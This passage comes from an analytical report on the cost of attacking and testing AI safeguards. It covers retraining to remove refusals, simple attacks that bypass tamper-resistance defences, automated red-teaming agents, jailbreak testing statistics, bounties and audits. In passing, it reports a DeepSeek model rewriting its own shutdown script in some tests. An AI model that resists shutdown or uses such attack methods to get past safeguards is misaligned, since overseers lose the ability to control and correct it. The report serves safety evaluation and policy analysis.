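That conclusion seems slightly too strong. Questions left out of the retraining are a better test of recovered knowledge, because a model can memorise the answers it trains on. On those questions, the unfiltered model scored 60.0% and the filtered model 45.3%. Preparation raised the filtered model's score only to 54.0%, which narrowed the gap from about 15 points to 6. With three runs per condition, even the remaining gap might be chance. Filtering may still slow an attacker down, but much less than the 10,000-step figure suggests.

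Rosati and colleagues also prove, by constructing an example, that a model's outputs can contain no information about the forbidden answers even though a single step of retraining recovers them. To certify a model as tamper-resistant, a developer therefore has to show that every practical way of restoring the knowledge is slow, not just that the knowledge is gone.

Some safeguards resist retraining but fail against simpler attacks. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tested two of them, TAR and SEAM, using attacks without retraining. Success rates were between 16% and 97%, compared with less than 10% when nobody attacked the safeguard. The paper proposes an additional defence that lowered these rates, but not to the level seen without an attack. Resisting thousands of steps of retraining provides little protection if a few minutes of editing has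 the same effect. Standard test suites that cover both retraining and other kinds of tampering, such as Hossain, Tseng and colleagues' *TamperBench* (2026), should make such weaknesses harder to miss.

### A release test that assumes the safeguards fail

If refusals cost a few hundred dollars to remove, testing whether a model refuses harmful requests is a poor measure of the risk of releasing its weights. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI removed the model's safeguards and measured what the model could do without them.

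Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget of at least $1 million. This attacker couldn't train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but could add a lot of training to a finished one. The researchers simulated this attack using OpenAI's own methods. They trained the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing, then tried to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they gave it a web browser and data from experts. For hacking, they trained it on 264 puzzles of the kind used in security competitions.

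OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions the company wanted to answer. The first was whether an attacker could raise the model to "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help towards creating a known threat. The second was whether the release would significantly advance open models' capabilities in biology.

The answer to both questions was no. The modified model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model below the High level, on all but one of the company's own biology tests. On tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web access. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss.

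Extra training hardly improved the model's hacking. The model solved none of the simulated network attacks without hints, mostly because it managed its time and tools badly. Repeated attempts could make up for some of this. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional-level puzzles if it had 367 tries at each. An attacker searching public code for flaws could tolerate that many failures, but they would probably expose someone attacking a live system.

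This approach assumes that removing safeguards costs nothing and measures what an attacker's money can buy, which suits a release that can't be undone. But the researchers used little training data and basic tools, and they didn't try putting the filtered biology documents back. They also didn't modify the rival open models, so they probably underestimated what those models could do and overestimated how much gpt-oss added.

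The test result also becomes outdated quickly. The weights of gpt-oss will never change, but training methods and the software around models keep improving, so an attacker in 2027 may get more capability out of the model than OpenAI could in 2025. A developer can repeat the test each year but can't recall the released weights if the result is bad.

### Open models as attackers

An open-weight model that contains no dangerous knowledge can still lower the cost of breaking other models. Closed models often refuse to write attacks, while open ones either write them or can be modified to do so.

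*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) presents a red-teaming agent from the security company Dreadnode. The operator describes in ordinary language what to test, and the agent chooses the attacks, runs them and reports the results. In a case study, its attacks on Llama Scout, an open-weight model from Meta, succeeded about 85% of the time without the operator writing any code.

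Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* reports that one person ran 674 attacks covering 68 harmful goals in about three hours. At $200 an hour, that is 89 cents of labour per attack. Dheekonda told the site that the model running the agent sometimes refused to set up legitimate tests, and that the most safety-trained models wouldn't produce attacks on the most sensitive subjects. The study therefore used Moonshot AI's Kimi 2.5 as both attacker and judge.

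The 85% figure is weak evidence about current systems. Llama Scout was more than a year old and not especially large, and a full assessment with the same tool takes days. Using one model as both attacker and judge may also have inflated the score. Dheekonda says that skilled people still do better on new kinds of attack, and nobody has formally compared them with the agent. The more important result is that refusals by closed models didn't stop the work, because an open model was available.

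Filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data won't prevent people from using an open-weight model to attack other models, because the attacker model needs to be persuasive and good at revising its prompts, while the target supplies the expertise. Each stronger open release therefore probably imposes a cost on companies that had no say in it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that attackers may also use open models to find flaws in similar closed ones without the closed model's provider seeing them do it.

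Open models can also make it pointless to attack a closed one. In September 2026, the data company Scale AI sent six models 1,849 prompts asking for help with hacking. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that people wrote all the prompts, using 20 different tactics, and that each was a single message. An automated judge counted an answer as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. An open-weight model did worst, with violations on 44% of prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the two best stayed under 1%.

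An attacker picking prompts at random from this set would need about 2.3 prompts per violation on the open model, more than 6 on any of the closed models and more than 100 on the best two. The difference between 2.3 and 6 hardly matters to a patient attacker. The open model's 44% violation rate is also a lower limit, since someone with the weights could remove its refusals.

Oathout and colleagues argue that most people who ask AI models about security are developers, students or defenders. A closed model that refuses to explain a common security tool fails these users without stopping attackers, who can ask a more permissive model. Scale sells red teaming to AI companies, but the argument follows from the earlier reasoning about lowest prices. Strict safeguards on a hosted model raise the cost of misuse only for tasks that open models can't yet do well enough.

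### How far open models trail closed ones

The range of such tasks depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. In its 2025 trends report, AISI put the gap at four to eight months. The four-month estimate came from a collection of standard benchmarks. The eight-month estimate, which AISI called an upper bound, came from the length of tasks models could complete. AISI has since measured the gap in hacking ability directly, and Epoch AI also tracks the gap on its *Open-weight models* page and related pages.

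| Estimate | What it measures | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| AISI, December 2025 | General ability and task length | 4 to 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Overall, the gap has changed little. Epoch AI measured an average gap in general ability of three months in 2025 and four months in 2026. AISI found that the gap in hacking, which was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, had since narrowed, but Epoch AI's later figure is at the upper end of AISI's new range. Allowing for differences in method, four to seven months is a reasonable current estimate.

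AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI gives the second comparison less weight because it ran few such simulations. It also warns that two closed models released in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made unusually large jumps, and that open models may not repeat them on the same schedule.

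The lag between closed and open models limits how long a closed developer's safeguards are useful. Suppose a new closed model can do something dangerous and costs $14,000 to jailbreak. If an open model can do the same thing six months later, the cost of getting that help drops to the cost of running the open model, so the safeguards have delayed cheap access by six months. The developer's next model may have new dangerous abilities that safeguards can restrict for another six months, so the spending isn't wasted, but it has to continue.

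### Release freely

Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing site Hugging Face, argues that open models help defenders most and that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Even cautious organisations accept that open weights have other benefits. AISI lists privacy, adaptability and stability, since users can keep their data to themselves and no provider can change or withdraw the model. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, requires access to the weights. Open weights are especially useful to independent testers, who can run millions of hostile prompts without asking permission or losing an account. Others can then repeat their experiments on the same model. Most of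 the controlled experiments on attack costs were possible only because of open models.

The case for open-weight release depends partly on how much a release lowers the cost of a successful attack compared with the cost of preventing one. If open models make finding a software flaw ten times cheaper for everyone, defenders who can patch quickly may benefit more than attackers, but probably not if fixing the flaw costs as much as before. None of the studies above measures the costs of both attack and defense on the same systems.

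### Release after a marginal-risk test

In deciding whether to release gpt-oss, OpenAI mainly considered what the model would add to what attackers already had. This follows the lowest-price argument, because another open model doesn't make misuse cheaper if an equally useful one already exists.

DeepSeek adopted a more formal version on 3 December 2026. According to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company remains committed to open weights but will approve its hosted service and downloads separately. A recent outside evaluation shows why the two need separate tests. A DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of tests with the provider's filters and 40% without them.

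The policy covers hacking, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and DeepSeek tests every candidate for release without the filters. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (观察者网, 2026), a Chinese news report, explains the policy's three levels. A model that scores below the best existing open model in a risk area is L1, and DeepSeek can release it after routine checks. A model that matches the best open model but not the best closed ones is L2 and needs a further analysis against fixed "red lines". A model that matches the best closed ones is L3, and DeepSeek won't release its weights unless that analysis shows a documented safety margin. An internal ethics committee must approve the release of L2 and L3 models, according to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026). The document disappeared from DeepSeek's website the next day, so it's unclear whether the policy is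 still in force.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that relative tests can let small increases in capability add up. If each of ten releases is only 3% more capable than the last, all ten may pass, but together they raise capability by about a third. DeepSeek's L1 has the same problem, because its threshold rises whenever any company releases a stronger open model. The red lines are meant to provide an absolute limit, but they apply only from L2 upwards.

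This position depends mainly on an estimate of how much capability a given budget can add to a model after release. OpenAI simulated an attacker with at least $1 million, who gained little hacking capability. If someone showed that $10,000 of extra training could make an ordinary open model much more capable than its rivals, comparing models as released would be of very little use for judging marginal risk.

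### Delay until defences exist

AISI calls the lag between closed and open models an "adaptation buffer". During this time, defenders with access to the best closed systems can find and fix weaknesses before the same abilities become available without safeguards. AISI doesn't propose a fixed waiting period, but its reasoning supports delaying some releases.

The length of a useful delay depends on how fast defenders work. If an open model would match a dangerous ability after five months and hospitals need nine months to update their systems, the hospitals would be exposed for four months. Delaying the release by four months would prevent this, provided no other developer releases a comparable model first. The most important estimate is therefore how much time and money defenders need for each fix. If defenders lack the money or don't use the time, a longer delay only postpones the benefits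 of release.

### Withhold above a capability threshold

Papadatos, of the AI safety organisation SaferAI, told The Next Web that Delangue's claim about defence is overstated and that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He thinks attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang, for example, can change its tactics faster than a hospital, in as little as a week. On this view, adding little to what is already available doesn't justify releasing a model's weights if the total capability is dangerous enough.

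The case for a threshold is strongest while tampering is cheap. If a safeguard reliably forced attackers to spend millions of dollars to restore a dangerous ability, a developer could release a more capable model with that ability removed. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls for developers to build safeguards into the model itself to achieve something like this, but acknowledges that the techniques are at an early stage. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that the United States should make safer open models a national priority, partly because most of the capable open models are now Chinese. Neither proposal can rely on tamper resistance yet, because the main evidence for the best safeguard comes from a $70 retraining attack, and much of its protection can be bypassed cheaply.

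Withholding weights also becomes less useful as training gets cheaper. OpenAI assumed that its attacker couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch, but AISI points out that the cost of developing a system of any given ability has historically fallen quickly. Once a criminal group or a less cautious company can afford to train an equivalent model, other developers' release thresholds no longer keep the capability out of reach.

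## Budgets for testing a model

Before releasing a model, a developer has to decide how much attack testing is enough to trust the result. The right amount depends on what attackers can afford. If an attempt costs 10 cents, an attacker with $1,000 can make 10,000 attempts. If the price falls to 1 cent, the same attacker can make 100,000, and a test that was big enough at the old price may now be too small.

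### What zero successes show

Suppose a tester makes n independent attempts and none of them works. The true success rate, p, could still be above zero, because rare successes may not show up in a short test. The chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result, the tester sets that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So n × p is about 3, and:

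highest plausible success rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a tester makes 1,000 attempts and none succeed, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 0.3%. The true rate could be zero, but the test is too small to rule out a rate near 0.3%, at which an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts would succeed about 30 times on average.

To show that this attacker should expect no more than one success, the tester needs 30,000 failed attempts, three times as many as the attacker makes. Even then, the attacker could have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Showing that this chance is below 5% takes 584,000 failed attempts, about 58 times as many as the attacker makes. At 10 cents each, they would cost the tester $58,400, compared with the attacker's budget of $1,000.

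These figures assume that the judge detects every success. If the judge misses 23.6% of real jailbreaks, as FAR.AI's did, the limit after 1,000 attempts rises from 0.3% to 0.39%.

### Related attempts

Attempts are rarely independent. A tester might make 1,000 attempts by trying 50 attacks on 20 harmful requests each. If an attack that fails on one request usually fails on the others too, the later attempts add little information. Statisticians correct for this by calculating an effective number of attempts, where m is the number of attempts per attack and r is the correlation between them:

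effective attempts = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

The table applies this to the 1,000 attempts.

| Correlation within each attack | Effective attempts | Highest plausible success rate | Possible successes in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 0.1 | 345 | 0.9% | 87 |
| 0.5 | 95 | 3.2% | 315 |
| 1 | 50 | 6% | 600 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly triples the limit. Successes would also be spread unevenly across attackers. Most might never succeed, while one who finds a universal jailbreak succeeds hundreds of times.

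The attacks may also resemble each other. Timm and colleagues measure the overlap between two jailbreaks by dividing the number of techniques they share by the number that appear in either. If two jailbreaks use four techniques each and share two, they overlap by a third. The redundancy factor in their cost formula is based on this overlap, but it weights each candidate by its chance of passing the tests, so it can't discount similar failures on models where nothing passed. For those models, they use the rule of 3 ÷ n, which in effect allows for three universal jailbreaks in a pool where they found none. This limit is too optimistic if many of the failed attacks relied on the same few weak ideas.

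In an adaptive attack, each attempt builds on the one before, so the tester should count whole searches instead of calls. If a search takes 90 calls, 1,000 calls are enough for only 11 searches. If all 11 fail, the next search could still have a 24% chance of success.

### Why a fixed test set loses value

The calculation also assumes that the test resembles what attackers will do. A fixed set of attacks stops doing so once developers have seen it, because they can block those exact prompts or train on them. The model then does better on the test while a reworded attack still succeeds. Attackers also learn which defences a developer uses and adapt to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although attack success rates had been near zero in the original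 tests of most of these defences.

An old test set is still useful for checking that known weaknesses stay fixed. Running new attacks alongside it shows how outdated it is. If 1% of the old attacks and 12% of the new ones succeed, the old set understates the success rate by a factor of 12. A testing budget therefore has to include money for new attacks each time.

### Three rules for setting a budget

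The simplest rule is to make a fixed number of attempts, such as 1,000 for each type of harm. Anyone can check whether a tester followed it, and the results are easy to compare across models. However, the rule treats cheap and expensive attacks alike, and it provides less assurance as prices fall. If attempts become ten times cheaper, the tester saves 90%, but 1,000 failed attempts are then consistent with as many as 300 successes by an attacker with $1,000.

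A tester can instead describe a particular attacker and match that attacker's resources. OpenAI did this for its open-weight model gpt-oss, assuming an attacker with at least $1 million for computing. A smaller attacker might have $10,000 to spend on one campaign against a model. If the tester runs ten such campaigns independently and all of them fail, the attacker could still have up to a 26% chance of success, at 95% confidence. Getting that limit below 5% takes 59 failed campaigns, which would cost $590,000.

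Under this rule, a fall in prices doesn't change the tester's bill, because tester and attacker both get more attempts for the same money. But the tester needs to allow for price falls after the test. If attempts will cost a third as much by the time the developer replaces the model, each campaign should include three times as many attempts now.

Researchers disagree about whether to limit the attacker's resources. Nasr and colleagues assume the attacker has plenty of computing power, and argue that a defence isn't secure if a cluster of processors can beat it in 24 hours. Ehghaghi and colleagues respond that real attackers have limited budgets, and that a weakness matters in practice only if exploiting it is worth the cost. They think developers should try to make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers rather than aim for perfect security. Ehghaghi and colleagues seem to be right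 about release decisions, since no current model would pass a test with unlimited resources. But the limit on the attacker's resources should be generous, because estimates of what attackers can afford soon go out of date.

The economic rule, which applies the Gordon–Loeb condition to testing, is to stop when the next dollar spent avoids less than a dollar of expected harm. Testing avoids harm only if the developer acts on the result, by fixing a weakness or delaying a release. Suppose a round of testing costs $50,000 and fixing a jailbreak avoids $500,000 of expected harm. The chance of finding a new jailbreak starts at 60% and halves with each round.

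| Round | Chance of finding a new jailbreak | Expected harm avoided | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | $300,000 | $50,000 |
| 2 | 30% | $150,000 | $50,000 |
| 3 | 15% | $75,000 | $50,000 |
| 4 | 7.5% | $37,500 | $50,000 |

The developer should stop after three rounds, having spent $150,000. If cheaper attacks double the harm each unfixed jailbreak would cause, and automation halves the cost of a round, the fourth and fifth rounds become worthwhile, but all five cost only $125,000. So when attack costs fall, the developer may need to run more rounds without necessarily increasing the budget.

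This rule is right in principle, but the harm estimate is mostly guesswork. Fixing one jailbreak also avoids very little harm if attackers have another that is just as cheap. A developer that counts only its own losses will stop testing too early. Matching a specific attacker's resources is more practical, because a tester can estimate money, hours and skill better than the harm from a rare catastrophe. A rough estimate of harm can still help in choosing which attacker to plan for.

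### A sample budget

The table divides a $250,000 budget for testing a hosted model for one type of harm, such as biological misuse. The assumed costs are 10 cents per attempt, 15 cents per answer judged and $200 per hour for a specialist.

| Item | Work | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated search | 200,000 attempts | $20,000 | 8% |
| Judging | 200,000 automated judgements and 100 hours of human checks | $50,000 | 20% |
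| Confirmation | 100 further attempts with each of 200 promising attacks, including judging | $5,000 | 2% |
| Expert testers | 500 hours | $100,000 | 40% |
| Retesting after three updates | 60,000 new attempts and 50 expert hours each time, including judging | $75,000 | 30% |

Automated judging costs more than the search, as it did for Gautam and colleagues. Confirming attacks is cheap because few reach that stage, but the cost depends on how precisely their success rates must be measured. The FAR.AI formula requires 21 attempts to distinguish an attack that works 95% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, and 441 to distinguish 80% from 75%. At 25 cents per judged attempt, that is about $5 or $110 per attack.

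Retesting takes a large share of a testing budget because a result applies only to the version tested. OpenAI, for example, changed the safeguards on GPT-5.5 several times after the UK AI Security Institute broke them. Each update can introduce a new weakness, so the tester has to try new attacks as well as the old ones.

Labour accounts for $150,000 of the $250,000 budget. If the automated work cost a tenth as much, the total would fall only to $160,000, and labour would make up 94% of it. The tester could instead keep the budget at $250,000 and run ten times as many automated attempts. That would help against attackers who rely on similar software, but probably less against a person with a new idea.

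The tester shouldn't commit the whole budget at the start. Random search costing a few thousand dollars found dozens of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5. After such a result, the tester can stop, report it and save the experts' time for a model that resists cheap attacks.

Testing with even the full budget could easily miss a serious weakness. If the 200,000 automated attempts were independent and all failed, an attacker making 10,000 similar attempts would have at most a 14% chance of success. But Anthropic's testers needed an estimated 1,736 hours to find one high-risk jailbreak in its production filters. At that rate, 500 hours of expert testing would have only a 25% chance of finding one.

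### What expert testing costs

Developers also buy expert testing through bounties, which pay people who find a specified weakness. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got answers to all ten of its biology and chemistry questions, and $10,000 to the first team that did it with several prompts. OpenAI was willing to pay 2.5 times as much for one reusable jailbreak as for a set of separate ones.

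In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 again, this time for a prompt that worked on five biology questions. In July, the company raised the reward to $50,000 for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and made the programme private and ongoing, according to OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026). The higher reward may mean that jailbreaks have become harder to find, but OpenAI sets the amount and may simply want more people to take part. The tasks also changed between 2025 and 2026, so the rewards don't show how the price of the same work has changed over time.

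Whether a $50,000 bounty is good pay depends on how long the search takes. At Anthropic's rate of one high-risk jailbreak per 1,736 hours, it comes to $29 an hour. If a tester needs only six hours, as the UK institute did for a cyber jailbreak of GPT-5.5, it is more than $8,000 an hour. Those searches involved different models and standards, but the difference in hourly pay shows why a bounty mostly appeals to people who expect to find a jailbreak much faster than average.

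A bounty is cheap for the developer because unsuccessful testers get nothing. For the same reason, an unclaimed reward is weak evidence of security. It could mean that 1,000 people tried for a week each or that ten people gave up after an hour. To use an unclaimed bounty as evidence, a developer should record how many hours people spent and which methods they tried.

Contests spread the money over more people. In October 2026, Gray Swan launched a prompt-injection contest with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored it, and Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios each week until 2 November. At $200 an hour, the prize money would buy 1,500 hours of specialists' time. A contest may attract many more hours because most entrants work for a chance at a prize, but the organiser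 can't direct them to the weaknesses that matter most.

Skilled testers may also be getting scarcer. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to test the best models. In the company's first contest, in 2024, a lawyer from Melbourne performed best, and clever testers could usually break even the better-defended models within about a day. Setting up an attack on an AI agent takes more technical skill than tricking a chatbot. Fredrikson still thinks a student without a technical background could become competent fairly quickly, and Gray Swan has added beginner challenges and training certificates. If training doesn't keep up with demand, expert hours will get more expensive even as the price of automated attempts falls.

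### Who pays and who has access

Developers pay for much of the testing and have the best access, since they can test a model before release, with or without its filters. They can also afford far more computing than outsiders can, as in the huge training run behind GPT-Red. But a developer that finds a serious problem may have to delay its product, which gives it a reason to test less thoroughly.

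Government institutes use public money and generally depend on developers for access before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the US government signed agreements in May to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Goryachev's blog post *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (2026), the White House reviewed a voluntary framework with four companies in August that lets developers submit a model up to 30 days before its release. Five people working full time could work about 850 hours in 30 days, which would cost $170,000 at $200 an hour. That would allow a substantial test of one type of harm, but only a limited one if the team had to cover biology, chemistry and hacking.

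*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House has kept its rulebook for frontier models private and that smaller AI companies are unhappy about it. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the rulebook requires a minimum amount of testing.

Outside evaluators' access to a model ranges from a customer's to nearly a developer's. FAR.AI used the same public services as any customer. Gray Swan also runs private contests for developers, sometimes using models without guardrails, and the vetted participants sign non-disclosure agreements. They can learn more about a model but may not be free to publish what they find. Auditors hired by a developer have the further problem of being paid by the company they are examining.

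### What the new audits require

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House in September and have until 31 December 2026 to hire an outside auditor. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check the monitoring, have an outside auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

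The companies have also pledged to form their internal teams and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that they have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for those controls in place. But the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor before any testing begins. None of the published commitments sets a minimum number of attempts, expert hours or dollars.

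Illinois will require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 operations. The requirement applies from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The law passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

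The Illinois auditor must have relevant technical expertise and no financial interest in the developer, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The developer has to provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. These rules reduce the conflict of interest but don't remove it, because the developer still chooses which auditor to hire each year.

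The Illinois law doesn't set a minimum amount of testing either. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks, which include following its own framework. A developer that promises 1,000 attempts per model could pass by making 1,000, even if attackers can afford a million. The auditor also has to assess internal controls, but the audit provisions don't require anyone to attack the model. Nor do they define whether the necessary "materials" include a version without filters.

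A legal minimum number of attempts would soon become too low as attacks got cheaper. Regulators could instead require developers to name the attacker they tested against and publish the number of attempts, the expert hours and the type of access. Illinois already requires the audit report to describe its methodology, so some of this information may become public unless developers redact it. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act would have the federal government license the organisations that audit large developers. The licensing body might be able to set testing standards and update them as costs changed.

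### Can small evaluators compete?

Small evaluators have a big advantage because they need only a single working attack to disprove a claim that a model is secure, while a developer needs a very large number of failed attempts to support it. FAR.AI's random searches cost a few thousand dollars per model and revealed serious weaknesses in models from two of the world's richest companies.

Open-weight models also help small teams do work that once needed more specialists or a developer's help. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken DeepSeek model to write harmful test requests, then had three other open-weight models rate them, because closed models often refused. The outside experts then only had to review the technical requests instead of writing them.

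Small evaluators are at the greatest disadvantage when they test well-defended models. Suppose a filter lets through 1% of attacks and the model behind it complies with 1% of those. If the two defences are independent, one attack in 10,000 succeeds. An outsider who can test only the whole system needs 30,000 failed attempts to show that the success rate is below 0.01%. An insider who can test each part separately needs 300 failed attempts against the filter and 300 against the model, or 600 in total, to show that each part fails less than 1% of the time. In practice, one disguise may defeat both defences, so the insider also has to test them together. Separate access still helps the insider find which part is weak.

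Better software won't necessarily close this gap. Nasr and colleagues wrote in 2025 that automated attacks on language models were slow and expensive, and that expert humans routinely did better. GPT-Red has since outperformed people in one test of prompt injection, but OpenAI doesn't share the tool. An evaluator without such a tool has to compete with developers, who can pay more, for the same small group of experts.

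Outsiders can probably expose badly defended models with cheap automation, and these are also the models attackers can misuse most cheaply. Evaluators need better access as well as money to judge the best-defended models. A developer could provide much of this access at little cost by protecting evaluators' accounts from bans and letting them test the model and its filters separately.
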